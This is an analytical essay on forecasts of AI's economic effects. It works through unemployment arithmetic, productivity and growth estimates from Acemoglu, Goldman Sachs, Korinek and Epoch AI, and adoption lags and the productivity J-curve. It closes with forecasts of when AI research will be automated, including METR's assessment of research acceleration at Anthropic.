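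The effect of those losses on unemployment depends heavily on their timing. Spread over ten years, they would affect 0.9% of workers a year. If each person took six months to find another job, unemployment would be 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5 points higher. If the same people lost their jobs in a two-year recession (4.5% of workers a year) and took nine months to find new ones, it would be 4.5 × 0.75 ≈ 3.4 points higher. The 2008 recession raised unemployment by about five points. Adding both increases to today's 4% gives about 12%, which is within Amodei's range, though this counts some layoffs twice.

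Forecasters could excuse a failed forecast indefinitely by saying that the job losses will come in the next recession. If exposed occupations lost no more jobs in a recession than similar occupations did in earlier ones, that would count strongly against forecasts of mass displacement. So would a shrinking gap for young workers while firms' use of AI kept growing. Unemployment near 4% in 2030 would make Amodei's warning look badly wrong, even though he only said what "could" happen.

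If the employment gap spread to older workers, that would be evidence against the view that AI has little effect on jobs. There is a hint of this among firms tracked since 2021, where employment of 26- to 30-year-olds grew about seven points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, but the gap almost vanishes after allowing for education. Rising layoffs of experienced staff in exposed jobs would be stronger evidence, as would a repeat of the Danish study with 2026 data in which employers that use AI heavily cut more jobs than others. In radiology, regulators and insurers may eventually let AI read ordinary scans alone. If hospitals still cannot fill their vacancies several years after that, it would show that demand for scans and radiologists' other duties protect their jobs, and that Hinton's advice was wrong for reasons that better AI does not remove.

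## Forecasts of economic growth and the speed of adoption

Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual economic growth range from less than 0.1 to 30 percentage points. The low figures come from multiplying a few estimates about existing tools. The high ones come from models in which machines eventually do almost all work, including invention. The forecasts also depend on how long firms take to adopt AI and reorganise around it.

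### Acemoglu's estimate, one input at a time

Daron Acemoglu's estimate, the lowest in Cunningham's collection, relies on Hulten's theorem. When one part of the economy becomes slightly more efficient, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly the percentage cost saving there multiplied by that part's share of output. If tasks that make up $5 of every $100 of output become 15% cheaper, the economy saves 75 cents per $100, so TFP rises by about 0.75%.

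The calculation needs the share of the economy that AI affects and the saving it brings there. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out the four numbers behind Acemoglu's figures:

- AI could substantially speed up tasks worth 19.9% of GDP.
- Using AI will pay off for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- AI cuts the labour cost of such a task by 27%.
- Labour accounts for 57% of the value of the work.

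Multiplied together:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0070

An earlier version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. The published version lowered the total to 0.66%, which implies an overall cost saving of about 14% on each affected task instead of 15%. Acemoglu expects the actual gain to be below 0.53%, because the early studies measured tasks that are easy to learn and have clear right answers.

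Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and the 57%, and replaced the other three inputs:

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Exposed share of 60% instead of 19.9% | 2.1% | 0.21 |
| Worth automating: 50% instead of 23% | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Labour saving of 40% instead of 27% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| All three | 6.8% | 0.68 |

No single change does more than triple the result, but together they multiply it by almost ten.

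The case for changing the second input is the strongest. The 23% comes from a study of software that interprets images, and using it in a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will get no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel allow for computing costs to fall by 22% a year, which by the same study's projections makes about half of the tasks worth automating. Their 60% is harder to defend. It comes from research that rated jobs by the abilities they need instead of by their tasks, and it measures a share of work, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP. Their 40% saving includes an experiment in which programmers worked 55.8% faster. Acemoglu left that experiment out, and METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, suggests he was right to. When Aghion and Bunel vary all the inputs within the ranges they found plausible, their estimates run from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage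 points a year.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses Acemoglu's framework, but counts a whole job as exposed if AI could do at least half of its activities. About 42% of jobs qualify. The model keeps Acemoglu's 23% figure, assumes gradual adoption, and projects a 1.5% productivity gain by 2035, about twice Acemoglu's. It leaves out new products and quality improvements.

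Goldman Sachs reached its much higher figure mainly by assuming that AI will take over more tasks. In the bank's 2023 report, Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani estimated that AI could raise US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. They judged that AI could do 13 of 39 types of work activity, up to a middling level of difficulty, and concluded that it could take over about a quarter of all work tasks. Acemoglu's equivalent share is 4.6% (0.199 × 0.23).

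If AI affects 25% of tasks instead of 4.6%, Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of 3.8% over ten years, compared with Goldman's 15%. If AI also saves the whole labour cost of those tasks, the gain rises to about 14% (0.25 × 0.57). This reconstruction is rough, because Goldman also assumes that displaced workers find other jobs and that firms buy enough equipment to keep them productive. That extra equipment raises labour productivity but not TFP.

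The two estimates also cover different periods. Acemoglu's covers the next ten years, while Goldman's ten years begin only after most firms have adopted AI. Goldman Sachs has also forecast that AI will start to have a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027 and will add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034. This growth figure is within the range Aghion and Bunel get from Acemoglu's formula.

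### Models in which machines replace most labour

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. To study very large changes, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh built a different kind of model, which Cunningham summarises. The model ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. The computing power behind the leading systems doubles about every six months, so machines take over harder and harder tasks, and in the baseline scenario they can do all of them within 20 years.

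Growth then rises sharply because labour stops being scarce. Firms can normally build more machines but not more people, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. For example, a second laptop barely helps a programmer who already has one. But if a machine can do the programmer's whole job, buying one is like hiring another programmer, and firms can keep reinvesting their output without running short of workers. In the baseline scenario, growth reaches 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85% because people compete with machines that firms can build in any number.

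AI Frontiers describes the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts as 25-fold, but this compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. Per year, the gap is more than 250-fold.

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu debated the harder question of what happens while people still do some of the tasks. Clancy described a simple case in which technological progress requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines take over half of the tasks and the people who did them stay idle, progress is no faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If those people retrain, twice as many people work on the remaining tasks, which then take half the time.

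The same arithmetic works for producing goods and services. If machines do a share s of the tasks at negligible cost, and everyone they displace moves to the rest, output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − s). The extra growth per year depends on how long the automation takes:

| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by | Extra growth if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.05 | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
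| 25% | 1.33 | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2 | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 10 | 26 points | 8.0 points |

These figures are too high, since machines cost money and many displaced workers do not retrain smoothly. Even the top row is about seven times Acemoglu's estimate, because he assumes AI saves only about 15% of a task's cost. Still, varying just the share of tasks that AI takes over and how long that takes reproduces most of the range of published forecasts.

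Clancy thinks the pace of automation over the past century was near the slow end. If machines take over 1% of tasks each year, and each remaining research task needs 1% more work because new ideas are getting harder to find, growth stays at its usual 2%. Growth could explode only if automation became much faster than that or covered every task.

Tamay Besiroglu, then at MIT and Epoch AI, expects economic growth to become much faster because firms can expand computing power by spending more on it, whereas engineers had to design each earlier machine for a narrow job. Besiroglu also rejects Clancy's assumption that the tasks AI cannot do strictly limit output. If AI could do 75% of tasks, ten times as many "digital workers" might match the effect of doubling all human labour, and Besiroglu expects the number of digital workers to grow by far more than that. By this reasoning, output could rise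 between tenfold and a hundredfold even if AI never learned the last quarter of tasks, while Clancy's assumption allows only a fourfold rise. Clancy reads history differently, noting that ports and factories could always have built more machines, yet growth stayed at 2%.

AI could make faster growth permanent by speeding up invention. Automating production, by contrast, raises output once, and growth returns to its old rate when AI has taken over all the tasks it can. Any number of people can use a new idea at once, so an economy with twice as many workers, machines and researchers produces more than twice as much. Besiroglu argues that slow human population growth has limited economic growth, and that AI researchers could multiply far faster. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated the effects of automation and invention separately in 2023. If AI makes office and other cognitive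 workers 30% more productive, and they account for 60% of the economy, output rises by 18% over ten years. They then add one percentage point of growth a year, indefinitely, for faster innovation.

Epoch AI's model, which Besiroglu later worked on with Ege Erdil, combines the effects of cheaper computing, automation and faster invention. It produces growth above 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The model assumes that an ideal planner decides how much to invest, and that planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025. The major AI firms actually committed roughly $300 billion, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Real investors either doubt the model's assumptions or cannot act on them, and both are reasons to expect slower growth than the model produces.

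In the 2023 debate, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that AI able to do most human work would raise growth at least tenfold for a decade or more, though he concluded that any estimate between 25% and 75% was reasonable. Clancy gave 10% to 20%.

### Electrification, computers and the dip in productivity

Factories had electricity for decades before it made them much more productive. Aghion and Bunel put the lag at about 30 years in both the United States and Europe. Early electric factories kept the layout of water mills, with a single engine turning a long shaft and machines lined up beside it. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) follows the economic historian Paul David in arguing that electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for owners willing to redesign the old one. In the 1910s, small motors gave each machine its own power. Owners could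 then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line.

Aghion and Bunel base a second estimate of what AI will add to productivity growth on the increases that accompanied electricity and computers. European productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in 1921–1932, then fell to 1.4%. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% in 1996–2007, as computers and the internet spread, then fell to 1.0%. Aghion and Bunel use the two increases, 1.3 and 0.8 percentage points, as their estimates for AI. This approach avoids guessing which tasks AI can do, but it assumes that AI will be about as important as electricity or computers, and much of the disagreement among forecasters is about that assumption.

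History is an even weaker guide to when AI will raise growth. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning (software that learns from examples instead of following written rules) began to displace older methods, so a 30-year lag would end about now. Counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the same lag would end in 2052. According to AI Frontiers, the lag was 40 years for electrification and 20 for computers, which would put the date between 2042 and 2062 if counted from 2022.

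Productivity can even fall while firms reorganise, before rising later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of its graph. Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a week, then assigns ten people to redesign its work around AI. Output drops to about 90 units, so measured productivity falls by about 10%. The new process is an investment, like a new machine, but national statistics mostly don't count it as one. If the redesign works, output may rise to 120 units two years later. A forecaster looking only at the first year would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive.

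Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, divides firms into three groups at different stages of the curve (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). Some have hired people to experiment with AI but have not benefited yet. Most have not seriously started. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use AI and are gaining a lot. This mixture produces a small average gain. If a tenth of firms became 15% more productive, another fifth became 5% less productive and the rest did not change, the overall gain would be only 0.5%.

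Economists disagree about whether the upturn has begun. Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve theory, thinks it has. He points to a doubling of US productivity growth in 2025, which he treats as the start of a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity (TFP), and that TFP growth had turned negative in 2026. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

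The J-curve makes this dispute hard to settle, because its supporters can explain weak productivity as investment and strong productivity as the payoff. Evidence from firms that adopted AI at different times is more useful than national productivity figures. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman Sachs had found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between AI adoption and productivity, though firms reported a median gain of about 30% in two particular uses. That fits the early part of a J-curve, but it would also fit a technology that will only ever have a few good uses.

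### How many firms use AI

In late 2025 the US Census Bureau estimated that 10% of companies were using AI, while Goldman Sachs put the figure at 37%, according to Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025). Most of the difference probably comes from which companies and which uses each one counted. Goldman surveyed 100 of its investment bankers about their clients, and an investment bank's clients tend to be large. The Census Bureau covers businesses of all sizes and asks whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, which excludes firms that tried AI earlier but no longer use it.

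In May 2026, AI Frontiers was still citing Census data that put AI use below 10% in most sectors. Adoption figures can mislead about AI's effect on growth. The Census share counts a company with 100,000 employees the same as a corner shop, so it may understate how much of the economy AI has reached. But a large firm counts as a user even if only one department has the tools. In the euro area, about 75% of large firms use AI, but fewer than a quarter of employees do so regularly.

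Goldman's economists noted that past productivity booms began when about half of businesses had adopted the new technology, roughly 20 years after the breakthrough. Starting from 10%, the share of US firms using AI would reach half in under three years if it doubled every year, or in eight years if it rose by five percentage points a year.

### Whether organisational change sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, however quickly the technology improves. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, to which the history of earlier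 technologies would not apply.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they restate the view that human and organisational change will limit the speed of its effects more than capabilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Critics of METR's time horizons have pointed to the same gap.

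Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster but clinical trials take years. Many sceptics stop there, whereas Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for example by accepting more computer simulation. They are more optimistic about growth than sceptics who only list bottlenecks, because governments and firms can remove some of them. But they give no date or growth rate that anyone could check, and almost any outcome short of a sudden transformation would fit their view.

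One reply is that AI can spread faster than earlier technologies did because less has to be built first. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) notes that many firms already have the data, computing power and cloud services that AI needs. An office worker can start using AI by opening a web page, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to install wiring and motors to use electricity. This removes much of the cost of getting started, but firms still have to redesign jobs, which was the slow part of electrification. The National Academies also warn that rapid deployment could weaken the productivity gains if displaced workers don't quickly find tasks at which they are at least as productive as before.

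AI might also help with its own adoption. AI Frontiers suggests that it could automate compliance work and speed up regulatory approvals, which electricity and steam could not. Besiroglu makes a related argument about more capable systems. Earlier machines did small parts of a job, so firms had to change everything around them. A system that could do everything a person can would be able to read the same emails and use the same software as the person it replaces, so the firm would need to change much less.

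Clancy answers that hundreds of small obstacles remain, none of them decisive alone. Laws require licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers. Some jobs need knowledge that nobody has recorded, so even a very capable AI might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice does. Crops take a season to grow. Besiroglu replied that many delays would shrink if society put a thousand times more thought into them. For instance, engineers could test dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Clancy found this plausible but speculative.

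How much AI could shorten the adoption lag depends on what causes it. Suppose adoption takes 20 years, with eight spent connecting software, writing procedures and filling in forms, and 12 spent replacing buildings, changing laws and waiting for managers to change their minds. If AI makes the first kind of work four times as fast, adoption takes 2 + 12 = 14 years. AI could therefore shorten the lag most for work that people do entirely on computers within one firm, and least in fields like radiology, where the law and insurers require a human signature.

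### Data-centre spending and productivity

Spending on construction and equipment for AI is already adding to GDP, whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that this buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the US economy would look like without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of this went on imports, mostly computers, which add nothing to US output. That leaves 1.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.3% of GDP, close to the model's estimate. Furman judges that the accompanying stock-market boom matters more, because it makes shareholders richer and they spend more.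 Together, the two have raised GDP by about 0.6% and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, of which data-centre spending alone accounts for about 0.1 points.

The simulation also accounts for the activity the boom displaces. The economy was already close to full employment, so extra demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages investment such as housebuilding. Private investment outside data centres and computing and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. If the boom ended and the AI share-price gains vanished, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman warns that these figures come from only one model.

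Furman leaves productivity gains out of this 0.6% and describes the signs of them as debatable and not large. Spread over the two and a quarter years since the boom began, 0.6% is about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year, roughly four times Acemoglu's estimate. Someone who checked Acemoglu's forecast against GDP could wrongly conclude that it was already too low, when the extra growth came from building data centres and from higher share prices. If the boom ended, they could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that the forecast was too high.

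Furman is more optimistic about productivity than Acemoglu. In July, he told 冯 that AI had probably added about half a point to productivity in total since 2019. His favoured forecast is that labour productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. That one-point increase is about what the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected from rapid AI progress. The resulting 2.5% is far below the 10% a year that Furman attributes to some people in Silicon Valley.

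### A model with a threshold

Slow growth so far could also mean that AI is not yet good enough at coordination. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) propose a model in which AI improves at individual tasks while the economy changes little, until AI becomes good enough at coordination. They stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

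They start from the fact that firms, not individuals, do most of the economy's work. In their example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers the reverse. Both skills are essential, so the model scores competence by the harmonic mean, which punishes weakness in either one:

competence = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ coding + 1 ÷ writing)

A coder or writer alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI system that scores 3 at both skills has a competence of 3, which is higher than that of any individual in the example, so it would look superhuman on a benchmark that tests one worker at a time. But a team of its copies also has a competence of 3, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses, and a human team that coordinates equally well produces more per member.

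Firms also differ in how well their members coordinate, which the model measures by a number c. Larger teams can divide work more finely, but they lose more time to meetings and misunderstandings. In the example, output per worker is highest at a size of:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

The best size is six people at 0.75, the value for the coders and writers, about 16 at 0.9, and 174 at 0.99. At 1 the limit disappears, because each extra worker adds more than is lost to the confusion they cause. People cannot reach that point because they have limited attention, lose information when they communicate, and have their own career interests. Copies of one AI system might, since they can pass on all their working notes and share the same goal. A giant firm made up mostly of AI could then produce more per worker than any human firm, and human employment could fall suddenly.

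Today's systems seem to be well below that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because of lost context, conflicting aims or poor checking. OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems also struggled to get them to divide the work. The model would therefore explain why high benchmark scores have coincided with small effects on employment and output.

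It explains them after the fact, though, as does the slow-adoption theory. The abrupt change also comes partly from the chosen formula, which assumes that the benefits of building on colleagues' work never run out. The paper calls this formula somewhat ad hoc. The paper's more general model loosens it, but shortages of chips or electricity could still stop a real firm from growing indefinitely. The model also describes only how firms end up at each level of AI ability, not how long they take to get there. A sudden change in what AI can do might reach GDP only gradually if existing companies had to rebuild themselves around it. The change would come sooner if new companies, with no old organisation to redesign, took their customers.

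## Automating AI research: shared benchmark forecasts, different dates

Forecasts of explosive economic growth mostly assume that AI will speed up invention. AI companies expect this speedup to happen first in their own research, so a forecaster's date for automating AI research often determines their later dates. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about that date mainly because they interpret high benchmark scores differently.

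### Two ways of reading a benchmark score

Lifland and the rest of the AI Futures Project extend measured trends until they reach a stated milestone. One milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A later one is the "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

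The group first estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons. In the group's *Q1 2026 timelines update*, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because horizons were doubling faster than expected. He also cut the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

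That second change shows how much the method depends on judgement, a problem the group listed among its "huge weaknesses" by August. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the group prefers to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so uplift takes as long to rise from 1.5 to 2 as from 2 to 3.

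Erdil doubts that such trends measure the abilities that matter most. In a 2025 conversation with Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI, he argued that AI had improved quickly at mathematics and code but much less at planning and common sense, abilities for which nobody had a trend line to extend. In one test, a model had to find a password in one of 16 files, knowing that if any file was empty, all the lower-numbered ones were too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but models opened files at random. Erdil also expected new obstacles to appear as AI overcame old ones. The computing power behind AI had grown about a billionfold in ten years, which could not continue for long.

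In a November 2026 discussion with Erdil, Kokotajlo replied that remaining weaknesses will disappear fairly quickly once AI has automated AI research. The podcast host's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's latest dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's latest dates, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

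| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Human-level AI around 2031 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |
| Erdil | AI that can do any remote job around 2055 | Full automation around 2040 |

The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The forecast of Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has moved about 15 years closer in under two years. In 2025 he gave fast progress in mathematics and fast revenue growth as reasons for an earlier, smaller shift. Patel asked Erdil and Kokotajlo how likely an intelligence explosion was before 2029, meaning that AI improves AI until it is more competent than any human expert. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, but it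 produces very different medians because only Kokotajlo's probability is above one half.

### Whether faster researchers mean faster research

Erdil says the main disagreement is now about a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, an AI company has a fixed number of chips, its AI systems learn to use them more efficiently, and the better systems then do better research, so progress feeds on itself for a long time before it slows.

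AI companies improve their models by training them with more computing power and by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and experiments, which need chips. AI can add research work much more easily than it can add chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard economic formula in which work and experiments matter equally:

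research speed = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

If the chips stay the same and researchers work four times as fast, research goes √4 = 2 times as fast. There is no upper limit, only a diminishing return. The bottleneck formula used earlier for software teams is stricter. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, research can never go more than twice as fast:

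| Researchers work faster by | Research speed, square-root formula | Research speed, half the time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.0 |

The two formulas give similar answers for small speed-ups, so early evidence can't easily separate them.

Even under the more generous formula, whether AI progress speeds itself up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which makes research √2 ≈ 1.41 times as fast. If each doubling takes 20% more research than the last, it arrives in 1.2 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 0.85 of the time, so progress speeds up. If each takes 60% more research, it needs 1.6 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 1.13 times as long, so progress slows down. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings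 (a thousandfold improvement) would take about 32 months in the first case and more than nine years in the second.

These invented figures show why people who agree on today's capabilities can disagree about the next three years. The outcome changes completely around 41% extra research per doubling. Erdil gives a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance over that period, because the evidence that the loop would continue for long seems too weak to justify a higher estimate.

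### METR's assessment of Anthropic

RE-Bench was an early sign that high benchmark scores would not settle when AI research would be automated. In 2025 the best AI system scored 1.13, compared with 1 for human experts. The benchmark was not saturated, since Epoch AI puts the highest possible score at about 1.82. Late in 2026 people were still doing much of the work of research engineers at AI companies, although the result, taken literally, implied that AI could do it.

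METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct public evidence on how much AI now speeds up AI research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

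The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

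METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the public models alone could support a story of one sudden jump, when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.)

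METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old rate, the figure Lifland and colleagues also use. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, the figure would be only about 1.3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

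Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research.

Anthropic's redactions affect the dispute over chips most. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether there is such a bottleneck, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding.

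### From doubled progress back to researchers' work

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calculates how much faster researchers must be working if progress has doubled. Suppose training compute and better methods normally contribute half of progress each. If training compute keeps growing at its usual pace, overall progress doubles only if methods improve three times as fast:

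0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of two to three times. Under the square-root formula, researchers must work between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9 times as fast. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra thinks they may now need to work about ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff say informally that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure of ten. This is weak support for that figure, since the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold gain very unlikely. Under its strict definition, a fourfold gain means a company would be indifferent between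 having AI and having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts instead from Anthropic's report that its staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Standard economic models then imply that AI coding tools make researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa's colleagues disagree with parts of this analysis, and the result assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line from the earlier period. In public software projects, AI increased lines of code by a much larger factor than finished releases.

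The assessment also provides a test of the stricter formula. If methods normally contribute half of progress, an AI-driven speed of 1.7 means that methods are improving 2.4 times as fast as before. Under the formula, researchers who spent half their time waiting for experiments could never exceed 2.0, so waiting must take up less than about 42% of their time. If the true figure is nearer 1.3, methods are improving only 1.6 times as fast, which the formula allows even if researchers spend half their time waiting, provided they do the rest of their work four times as fast. METR's central estimate therefore counts against a severe shortage of chips for experiments, but its low estimate does not.

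### How forecasters changed their dates

Lifland and colleagues had expected much less. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. After METR's report they recalculated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
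| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly closely, but they share much of their evidence, which comes largely from Anthropic or from METR's work there. If METR's estimate of 1.7 is too high, several of the dates are too early. The February 2027 date is also less than three months away, and it depends on treating an uncertain estimate as an observation. When a model gives an observation a 4% chance, either could be wrong, so a careful forecaster would settle somewhere between the two. Adding a requirement that AI had sped progress up by 1.2 times in May moves the date later, because the growth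 since then looks less steep.

The group's own scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, the year they considered most likely, although their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put that transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven speed-up of research at Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario. If so, research automation arrived earlier than the benchmark scores suggested, whereas people who distrust benchmarks would usually expect it to arrive later.

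Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and Patel also revised their forecasts. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz notes. Earlier in 2026, Patel, who once argued that AI becomes impressive quickly but useful slowly, had put superintelligence most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) lowers the estimate for AI that matches the best human AI researchers to a couple of years at most, citing METR's assessment and AI's rapid progress in fields where answers are easy to check.

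### Which research tasks AI can do

OpenAI has published more about individual tasks than Anthropic has. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It warned that overall progress probably would not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

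A follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that OpenAI's agents had completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March. So an intern that can sometimes do a task of several days still fails to finish more than half of afternoon-length tasks on its own. The best public systems that METR has tested pass half of its checkable tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours, so the deployment gap is large even at a company that builds the systems.

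However, the odds of success rose 2.9-fold in seven months, from 0.30 to 0.85. If they kept rising at that pace, agents would complete about 71% of such tasks in May 2027 and 87% in December 2027.

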